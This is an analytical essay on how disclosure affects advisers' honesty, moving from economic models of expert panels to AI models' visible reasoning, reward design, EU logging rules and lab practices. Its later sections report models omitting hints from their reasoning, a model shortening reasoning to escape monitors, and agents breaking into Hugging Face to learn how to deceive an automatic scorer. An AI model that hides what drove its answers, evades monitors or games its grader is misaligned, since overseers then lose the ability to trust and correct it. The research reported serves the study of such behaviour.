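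In this model, publishing the expert's interest can backfire, but publishing his name and report does not. This differs from Prat's result because an expert who must show evidence cannot fake the smart signal. Secret reports only make it easier for him to keep quiet. When reports are public, consulting a second expert makes the first more willing to reveal bad news, because the second may reveal it anyway. When reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell which expert found the decisive evidence, so each gets less credit for producing it.

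### Keeping a file on a possibly biased adviser

A principal who cannot make an adviser declare his interest might try to infer it from his past recommendations. Avery and Meyer, whom Prat cites, showed that keeping a record of those recommendations can backfire.

For example, a manager might advise an employer on job candidates, half of whom are good. Half of all managers are fair and recommend only good candidates, while the rest recommend everyone. The employer keeps a file of recommendations but never learns how good the candidates were. If she expects managers to behave this way, one recommendation lowers her estimate of the chance that the manager is fair from 50 per cent to 33, and one rejection raises it to 100.

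Suppose a fair manager cares more about a second candidate, who is applying for a much more senior job. He can make his next recommendation more convincing by rejecting the first candidate, even if she is good. A biased manager has the same reason to reject her. If both reject her, the employer learns nothing about the first candidate or the manager. Without the file, a fair manager would have no reason to reject a good candidate.

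The file does harm here because the employer treats a recommendation as evidence of bias and later learns nothing that would correct that impression. If she could see how well her hires performed, a fair manager could recommend a good candidate and expect the candidate's performance to clear him of suspicion.

### Publishing only the number of conflicts

Lukyanov and Salakhov compare three cases for a panel of advisers. The principal may know each member's interest, only how many members lean each way, or neither. The second case does not arise with a single adviser, whose interest the principal either knows or does not.

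Each expert on the panel has private evidence on a question such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. Each also has an interest that favours either approval or rejection, and the two interests are equally common. Experts do not know their own ability. They file reports under their own names without seeing anyone else's. An auditor then publishes each expert's interest by name, only the number of experts on each side, or nothing about their interests. The experts know in advance which rule applies. The right answer eventually becomes public, and outsiders revise their opinion of each expert's ability.

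An expert whose evidence agrees with her interest reports the evidence. If the two conflict, she has to choose between protecting her reputation and avoiding the consequences of reporting against her interest, such as an angry sponsor.

Suppose that experts read the evidence correctly 70 per cent of the time on average, and follow it one time in five when it conflicts with their interests. On a panel of ten, six have interests that favour approval, but eight approve. Two experts may have gone against their interests to approve, or three may have done so while a fourth went against hers to reject. The extra approval and the rejection cancel out, so the chance that approval is right is 89 per cent in both cases. A reader who had the experts' names could tell which case it was, but would reach the same conclusion about the drug. If the auditor published nothing, the reader would put the chance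 at only 72 per cent.

Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, in their model, the count is as informative as the names if experts behave the same way under both rules. This holds even if interests are unevenly divided or tend to go together, but it can fail if different interests distort reports in different ways. In one of their examples, the same reports and count favour one answer by almost two to one, or the other by more than three to one, depending on who holds which interest.

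### Why naming a conflict excuses the expert

Experts may not behave the same way under both rules, because names affect what outsiders conclude about each of them. Take an expert whose interest favours approval but whose evidence favours rejection. Half of all experts are able and are right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest are right 60 per cent of the time. Outsiders expect an expert in her position to follow her evidence one time in ten. Her expected reputation, as the percentage chance that she is able, is then:

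| | She rejects, as her evidence suggests | She approves, as her interest suggests | Reward for following the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests secret | 50.4 | 49.6 | 0.8 |
| Interests named | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0.2 |

If outsiders know her interest and she rejects the drug, they can be sure that she followed her evidence. Her reputation then rises a lot if she is right and falls a lot if she is wrong, but on average it stays at 50 per cent. Her only reason to be honest is therefore the reputation she would lose by approving, which is very little because outsiders expect almost anyone with her interest to approve, whether able or not. Disclosing the interest gives her an excuse for a wrong approval, which would count against her like any other mistake if the interest were secret.

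This resembles moral licensing, except that the audience excuses the experts. Cain's advisers may have felt less guilty after disclosing their interests, whereas these experts care only about their reputations and what they would lose by opposing their sponsors.

Lukyanov and Salakhov start with a panel on which every expert follows her own interest, and calculate how quickly the reward for honesty grows as experts begin to follow their evidence instead. The rates for names, secrecy and a count on a very large panel are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5, regardless of the experts' ability.

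Disclosing the count does better than disclosing names because outsiders cannot excuse any particular expert. It can also do better than secrecy because outsiders can compare the reports with the number of interests on each side. If 50 of 100 experts lean towards approval and only 49 approve, at least one expert must have rejected the drug against her interest. Outsiders don't know who, so each of the 51 who rejected it gets a small share of the credit or blame. One expert's report therefore affects how outsiders interpret everyone else's. Each effect is tiny, but on a large panel they add up to the extra unit.

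On small panels there are too few colleagues for this to outweigh the excuse. The formula in the paper gives the following rates, on the scale where names score 1 and secrecy scores 4:

| Members of the panel | Rate with a published count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 4.8 |

On a panel of one, disclosing the count is the same as disclosing the name. On any larger panel, the count gives members a stronger incentive to report honestly than names do, but it gives a stronger incentive than secrecy only once the panel reaches ten members, and the difference at that size is slight. A committee of five would report more honestly under secrecy, though readers would find its reports harder to interpret.

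### How much a count could achieve

The ratio describes panels on which hardly anyone reports against her interest, where the rewards are small, as the table of reputations showed. It changes as experts become more honest. With the same abilities, secrecy rewards honesty about 2.3 times as much as naming does if experts follow their evidence in half of all conflicts, but no more than naming does if they always follow it. The count's advantage over secrecy also disappears on large panels once many experts report against their interests.

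Lukyanov and Salakhov find that a count can produce some honest reports when secrecy and naming produce none, but their conditions for this result are demanding. The formulas require a panel of at least 12 members if experts are right 60 per cent of the time on average, and at least 42 if they are right 70 per cent of the time. Above about 72 per cent, the conditions cannot hold, although a count may still work better than names.

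The gain can also be small. If each expert's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time and reputational concerns are in the middle of the range that meets the conditions, the paper's approximation for very large panels implies about one report against interest for every four panels. A reader who used the count would choose correctly about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the other two rules. A single expert who always followed her evidence would be right 70 per cent of the time.

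The rule also depends on experts sealing their reports before the auditor publishes the count. If they knew in advance that nine of ten members favoured approval, they could adjust their reports to that number, and the results would no longer apply.

Outsiders must also be unable to work out the interests for themselves. That is a serious restriction in medicine, where researchers are supposed to name their sponsors whenever they publish, so readers can find in a journal article what a count was meant to hide. A count also reveals each member's leaning if they all lean the same way, which could easily happen on a panel whose members have all worked for the drug industry.

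The model allows for questions that nobody ever settles, such as whether a drug caused a rare side effect. On these questions, secrecy and naming provide no initial incentive. On a very large panel, a count still provides three-quarters of the initial incentive that secrecy would provide if the truth came out, because outsiders can use each expert's report to help judge the others. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this only for panels on which almost every expert follows her interest, and they do not show that honest reporting would become established.

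They know of no institution that follows their rule exactly, and they did not test it with real people. An experiment could apply the three rules to a panel in turn to test whether experts report against their interests more often under a count. It would also show whether a count makes advisers feel that the audience has been warned, as Cain suspected the advisers in his experiments felt.

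## AI advisers that show their reasoning

Unlike the experts on these panels, an AI model has no reputation to protect with future employers and no sponsor to anger, so Prat's argument does not automatically apply to it, although several parts of his model carry over. Suppose the clinic asks an AI model to read a patient's scan. The action is its recommendation to operate or to prescribe tablets, and the consequence is whether that treatment turns out to be right.

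Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is a further kind of disclosure, because the clinic can see the answer either way. The chain of thought comes before the decision, like the recording of a case meeting, but it may leave out what really settled the matter, as the doctor's letter to his patient may. Users often see only a shortened version. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead of the full text.

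### What takes the place of a career

An AI model has a counterpart to career concerns only if it is rewarded for what people think of its output. This can happen in training, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on an evaluator's opinion of the output, that opinion shapes the model's behaviour somewhat as the wish for a good reputation shapes a doctor's. A company can produce the same effect by releasing whichever version of a model its evaluators like best, or by changing the next version to win back customers who left because they disliked the advice.

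In the clinic example, the treatment that training favours depends on what the score measures. When the scan shows no sign that the patient needs surgery, tablets are right two times in three. If the model scores a point for each correct treatment, it averages 2/3 by prescribing tablets and 1/3 by operating, so training favours tablets. Suppose instead that the score is the probability the director assigns to the model being able, and that she expects it to follow its scans. The model then averages 1/3 with tablets and 5/9 with an operation, the same as Prat's doctor, so training favours operating. Real evaluators mostly score how good an answer looks rather than how able the model must be, but they could produce the same distortion if they treated a bold diagnosis as a sign of a good answer.

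The closest visible sign of a career concern is reasoning about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI found that metagaming increased slightly during training, by amounts that varied between data sets. In a simulation of its employees' coding tasks, 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs contained signs that the model was treating the task as a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weak evidence that concern for the grader drives the answers. OpenAI used another model to find such passages, and it acknowledges that reading them cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

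The analogy also fails in several places. One is that in Prat's model, the same person watches the expert and decides his future, whereas with an AI model, the user usually reads the advice while the developer sets the rewards. A patient who reads the model's reasoning therefore gives it no incentive to conform unless the developer collects her opinion and trains on it.

The developer also writes the formula for the reward, which a patient judging her doctor cannot do. It can therefore read a model's reasoning and give it no weight in training, which makes training more like Holmström's 1979 model. Anthropic (2025) reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. But a developer that reads the reasoning of several versions before choosing which to release may be tempted, like Prat's director, to use what it has read.

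A model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, whereas a doctor can reach a decision without writing a letter about it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether models depend on their written reasoning by inserting errors into it and measuring the effect on what follows. It finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much they depend on it. When the answer does depend on the text, hiding or changing the text in training can also change the advice.

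Finally, researchers can ask a model about the same case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, without it remembering the earlier consultations. They can't do this with a doctor reading a scan, because he would remember the first reading. Repetition allows much more direct tests of what drove a model's answer than anyone could run on the Fed's committee.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

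A developer who wants better advice can reward the model for correct answers or for good reasoning along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the two rewards roughly as follows. The result reward is

*R* = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The step reward is

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ,

where each *r* is the score for one step, given the question and the steps before it.

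Suppose a model works out a drug dose in ten steps and makes a mistake in the seventh. A result reward gives it no credit, even for the six correct steps before the mistake, while a step reward gives it credit for those six. If the model instead makes two errors that cancel out, a result reward rewards the whole solution and makes both errors more likely next time.

Result rewards are favoured because they are hard to game. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as reliable when the program that checks the answers is trustworthy, but too sparse to show which steps helped. Step scores give more guidance, but they usually come from another trained model, which may be biased or reward the wrong things. Adding up the step scores can also lead training to favour padding. If each step can score up to 1, a solution with ten steps worth 0.9 each earns 9, while an equally sound solution with three such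 steps earns 2.7.

The effect of scoring each step depends largely on what the score measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that a solution beginning with the steps so far ends in a correct answer, as when a chess coach judges a move by how often it leads to a win. A score for how competent a step looks to an evaluator, rather than where it is likely to lead, could put the model under the same pressure as Prat's doctor.

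*Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential early comparison by Lightman and colleagues, showed that supervising individual steps can improve mathematical reasoning, according to the textbook. Developers have since also succeeded by rewarding results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded only results when training its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI has not published its full method for the models o1 and o3.

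Recent direct comparisons favour step rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with different mixtures of the two rewards, then tested them on 1,319 questions:

| Share of the reward from steps | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 |
| None (results only) | 53.8 |
| 10 per cent | 49.3 |
| 50 per cent | 57.4 |
| 90 per cent | 61.1 |
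| All | 63.7 |

The model rewarded only for its steps beat the model rewarded only for its results by ten percentage points. However, the model that got 10 per cent of its reward from steps did worse than the one that got none, which is odd if step rewards simply add useful guidance. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect chance in training or an interaction between the two scores, but the ten-point gap is harder to explain that way.

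*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that step rewards worked better than result rewards alone in a more practical task, data analysis. With step rewards, the model answered 78.7 per cent of questions correctly on one test and 64.8 per cent on another, both higher than with result rewards alone. One possible reason is that the model kept trying varied approaches and improving under step rewards, while under result rewards its attempts became much more alike after about 200 training steps and its reward stopped rising.

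These studies use problems with answers that a program can check, but much advice can't be checked this way. Whether someone should change jobs may never have a clear answer, and whether a treatment prevents a relapse may take years to learn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that developers score open-ended answers with a learned reward model, an automated evaluator. The "result" reward is then also a judgment of the output. Prat's warning applies most strongly here, because an evaluator who rewards what merely looks expert has no observed outcome to correct the mistake. The mathematics results cannot show whether step rewards would reduce this problem or make it worse.

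Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative without correcting the model's behaviour, so OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for faithfulness. The steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose everything important that influenced the answer.

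Their example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, whose perimeter a model correctly calculates as 30 centimetres. Someone then inserts a false line into the question, claiming that the sum is 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the inserted line, a reader will think it made an addition error. The reasoning then fails the third condition because it conceals the cause of the mistake.

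Barez and colleagues collect many real cases in which a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models then tended to choose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry question with a hint that the answer was 4, and its derivation reached 4 by inventing a piece of arithmetic. Sometimes the answer is correct even though the reasoning contains a mistake. For example, a model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction.

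Researchers measure how often a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by asking a question twice, once with a planted hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

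Later figures are higher for many models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Overall, models least often acknowledged hints suggesting they had already given a certain answer (35.5 per cent), followed by hints about what the user believed (53.9 per cent).

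These percentages depend on the scoring method and the kind of hint. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

The result also depends on which text the reader sees. Young counted keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer because of a hint 819 times. Its reasoning mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of these cases, but its final answers never did. A patient who receives only the final answer would get no warning about the hint, even when the reasoning mentioned it.

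In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a model's failure to mention a hint may show only that its written reasoning is incomplete. A model performs a vast number of calculations at once, and a short text must leave out most of them. When they let models write more, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer by changing which arguments appear in the written reasoning.

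Part of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues require a faithful text to be complete, so they would reject a text that Zaman and Srivastava might call faithful but compressed. For someone taking advice, it matters which things the text leaves out. A doctor's letter can omit how his eye moved across the scan, but not that a drug company suggested the diagnosis. Omitting a planted hint that changed the AI's answer is closer to omitting the drug company's suggestion.

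Incomplete reasoning can still expose bad advice. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and state their estimates, their rule and their decision before each move. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the chance it needed to break even at 16.7 per cent. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised the bet, but it only matched the existing one because the hand looked weak. Anyone reading those lines could see that the decision did not follow from the rule. Of 218 such departures, all but one were too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

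Overseers have similar reasons to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. Barez and colleagues, in a November 2026 version of their paper, also recommended using visible reasoning for monitoring, but still said it is not enough to explain a model.

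That benefit may be shrinking. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra could also control its reasoning text better and complete much harder tasks without writing any. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could complete this way had grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, so evasion may be limited mostly to tasks it can do without written reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. On OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than its predecessor, even though its reasoning was less informative.

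### Telling a model that someone is watching

If models respond to observation as people do, telling them they are being monitored might change their reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this in December 2025 with 11 models and 9,154 trials. The questions were multiple choice, and each planted hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint tagged the wrong option as verified, and another claimed that a user who is usually correct had chosen it.

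The main experiment had 5,788 trials and three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, 20.7 per cent of responses mentioned the hint. When Mehta added a notice that researchers were monitoring and logging the reasoning, with a request that it be accurate, the figure rose to 21.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. When the instructions explicitly said to look for hints and report them, 100 per cent of responses mentioned the hint.

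Some models changed more than the average. With the notice, mentions rose from 7 to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and fell from 29 to 25 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. But each model had only about 200 trials or fewer under each set of instructions, and with 11 models, a few such changes could easily occur by chance.

This experiment does not test Prat's mechanism, because Mehta attached no reward to what the log showed and the models had already finished their training. The notice also did not change what anyone could see, since Mehta recorded the reasoning under all three sets of instructions. Finally, Mehta measured whether the text mentioned a hint, not whether the model answered against its own evidence.

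In a smaller experiment of 1,100 trials, some notices did mention stakes, promising higher ratings for transparent reasoning or warning that reviewers would flag hidden influences. The basic notice produced mentions in 33.2 per cent of responses, and a notice combining all the promises and warnings produced 39.5 per cent. With about 220 trials per notice, that difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. No rating followed, so the stated stakes could influence a model only if its earlier training had taught it to respond to such words.

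To test this properly, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same scans, rewarding one for correct treatments and the other for how capable an evaluator judged it to be after seeing each treatment and its result. If Prat's argument carries over, the copy rewarded for the evaluator's opinion should go against its own reading of the scan more often, and be right less often, when condition (4) fails.

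Telling a model about a monitor can still affect it when nothing is at stake. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, such a notice alone could lead GPT-6 Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI gives no figures for this, and counting how often a model mentions hints might miss the effect.

Mehta's scoring is a further weakness. A program counted a response as acknowledging the hint if it contained part of the hint or certain words, including "hint", "notice", "expert" and "note that". A response that said "note that the patient is elderly" would therefore count, while an unusual paraphrase of the hint might not. A response saying that the question contained no hints would also count as reporting one. This may help explain why the instruction to report hints produced a perfect score when hints were present, and "reports" in 68.2 per cent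 of trials when Mehta had planted none. Nobody checked the program's decisions by hand. Such errors can be large. In Wang's poker study, a program that searched Claude Haiku's text for phrases found a mismatch between the model's stated decision and its move in 26.4 per cent of cases, but the figure was 0.7 per cent when the model had to mark its decision explicitly.

Mehta's percentages also measure something different from Young's. Young counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, whereas Mehta counted every trial, and models chose the hinted option in only about 22 per cent of them. In one example, a model correctly answered what GDP stands for without mentioning a tag that recommended another option, so the omission concealed nothing that affected the advice. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, models answered yes in 99.4 per cent of the trials with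 ordinary instructions. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out, but a leading question can produce a yes even if the model noticed no hint.

Mehta also measured what an instruction to report hints does to the answers, in a separate test of 660 trials:

| Per cent of trials | Ordinary instructions | Notice of monitoring | Instruction to report hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response mentioned the hint | 51.4 | 45.9 | 86.4 |
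| Answer was correct | 43.6 | 44.1 | 27.7 |
| Model chose the hinted wrong answer | 29.5 | 35.0 | 53.2 |

Accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower with the instruction. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but some of it may reflect harder questions, because Mehta did not use matched questions under each set of instructions. The rest probably arose because the instruction drew the model's attention to the hints and told it to decide whether to follow them. Every hint was wrong, so more attention to them could only do harm. If the hints had usually been right, the same instruction might have raised accuracy. The test therefore shows that requiring disclosure can change advice, as it did in Cain's experiments, but not that it generally makes advice worse.

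### What displayed reasons do to the reader

Visible reasoning can also change whether people follow a model's advice. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw eight problems, four of them with wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

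| Per cent | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as those who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favourable than the paper's conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them. But each group had only 25 people, and the improvement from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent is about 1.3 times its standard error even if we treat every judgement as independent, so the study does not firmly establish a benefit either.

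The best display also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and people accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. Their judgements would then be correct about 59 per cent of the time with the answer alone, 66 per cent with arguments on both sides and 72 per cent with the full reasoning. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. In practice people would probably learn to trust a better model more, but arguments against its answers are less useful when few of those answers are wrong.

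People were also poor judges of which texts helped them. They rated the full reasoning as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer as the most helpful, although a different model had written it afterwards. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent). Confusing reasoning may have been a useful sign that the answer was wrong.

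*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation. Those who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the prediction more often than those who saw none, but explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right, seemingly because the additional predictions they followed were largely wrong.

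Explanations may help more when readers can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a model's explanations gave the highest accuracy on verbal logic problems, ahead of explanations by human experts. On visual puzzles, the model's explanations did no better than its answer alone. A reader can test each line of a logical argument against the question, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and an explanation of why a particular student should fail is harder still.

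Nobody can score advice on personal dilemmas as right or wrong, but researchers can ask which adviser people prefer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. For example, a user who puts family first must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. Two advisers recommend family time, one because being present is a way of caring for the family, and the other because it leaves the user free for a better job later. The third recommends the promotion because the money will support the family.

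Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative in terms they accept. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than using the person's own choice, so some participants may have picked the "opposite" advice because they agreed with it.

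The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, with no clear favourite among the three. Participants also became less willing to use any of them as the adviser's role grew. They declined all three in 12 per cent of cases when they needed only a consultation, 27 per cent when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. Reasons that make people want to consult an adviser are apparently not enough to make them hand over the decision.

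The study measures what people like, not whether the advice served them well. In preparing the study, the researchers asked a model to argue for each decision in every dilemma from each of the two conflicting values, and it always could. Reasons that appeal to a user's values are therefore little evidence that the recommendation suits her. A developer that trained a model on preferences like these would reward it for giving reasons that users like, whichever decision it recommended.

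## Logs of AI advice and who may use them

A log is a record that a system writes automatically as it runs. A clinic that uses an AI model to read scans has to decide whether to log only the recommended treatment or also the scan, the model's reasoning and what the doctor did next. It also has to decide who may read the log and when. The model's developer has to decide whether anything in the log will affect how it trains the next version or which version it releases.

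People call all four decisions "transparency", but each can change without the others. The Fed's staff taped its meetings for years, and the members grew cautious only when they learned that outsiders would read the transcripts. Similarly, two clinics could keep identical logs of the same AI model, but if one sent its log to the developer for training and the other locked its log away until a patient complained, only the first log would affect the model's incentives.

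### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI model that forecasts a shop's sales would probably not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

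The rule does not mention reasoning. A regulator could argue that a medical model's reasoning helps identify risks, but a company that had logged the scan, the recommendation and the time could reply that it had recorded the relevant events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, similarly describes current logs as lists of inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, a log could show that a doctor accepted the recommendation of tablets without showing whether he had looked at the scan.

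The company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The supplier's duty is in Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, and the user's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months can be too short for advice. If a model predicts in January whether a patient will relapse within a year, a clinic that deletes the log in July cannot compare the reasoning with the result. The wording about purpose seems to call for a longer period here, but the clinic has to work that out for itself.

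An authority can obtain a supplier's logs by making a reasoned request and must keep them confidential, according to Article 21 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These rules give patients and the public no access to the logs. They also don't ban using logs to train or select models, and whether logs are used this way matters most for the model's incentives.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of the four articles.

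A scan reader that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. The Commission may also limit some of the supplier's duties, including logging, where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection. If a company puts the scan reader on the market before August 2028 and never significantly changes its design, the duties will not apply to it unless it is intended for public authorities. In that case, they will apply by August 2030.

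The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to keep data and explain their systems. Such an order could cover reasoning, but it cannot recover a log that a company has already deleted. The Office has five years to act on an infringement, while the minimum period for keeping a log is six months.

### What the companies do with reasoning

Companies therefore largely set their own rules for disclosing their models' reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the full text (see the previous section). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three, declines to recommend publishing the full text. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that publication would pressure companies to tidy up the reasoning, making it less useful for catching misbehaviour.

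Greenspan made a similar argument against publishing the Fed's transcripts, though the Fed's members would have censored themselves, while a company worried about its reputation would train its model to write more presentable reasoning. The companies also have another reason for secrecy, since rivals could train their own models on the full text. The Forum's argument may still be right, but its members would have this reason for secrecy even if it were wrong.

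The Forum prefers that developers train reasoning only to improve answers and actions, not to "look nice". It accepts that rewarding individual steps may prove worthwhile even if this makes the reasoning harder to monitor. The brief contains no advice on how long companies should keep the reasoning or which outsiders should be able to read it.

OpenAI describes reasoning as a useful signal for monitoring models in training and after release. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor that reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning in training, against its own policy. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less revealing, but it could not rule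 out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading would make reasoning less revealing.

Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has more than once accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the training reward. The largest case involved about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the company took a long time to notice it. Redwood Research warns that someone who later reads such a model's reasoning might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. It adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning, and that the company takes more care over the safeguards it does rely on.

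Prat's director might break her promise not to read the file because she gains by reading it, whereas these companies broke their own rule accidentally. A written policy is therefore weak protection, and a developer would do better to build training software that passes only the final answer to the program that calculates the reward.

### What the records of one incident showed about motive

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator, and the third works for Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report.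 They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

Judged by their actions alone, the agents seemed to be after the answers to their test. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's early account, reported that they had broken in to steal solutions. After studying the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they were often right. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the permitted way.

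If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have dealt with the problem by guarding the answers better. Since they were trying to get past the scorer, OpenAI also has to look at the impossible tasks and at how it rewards agents that cannot do them.

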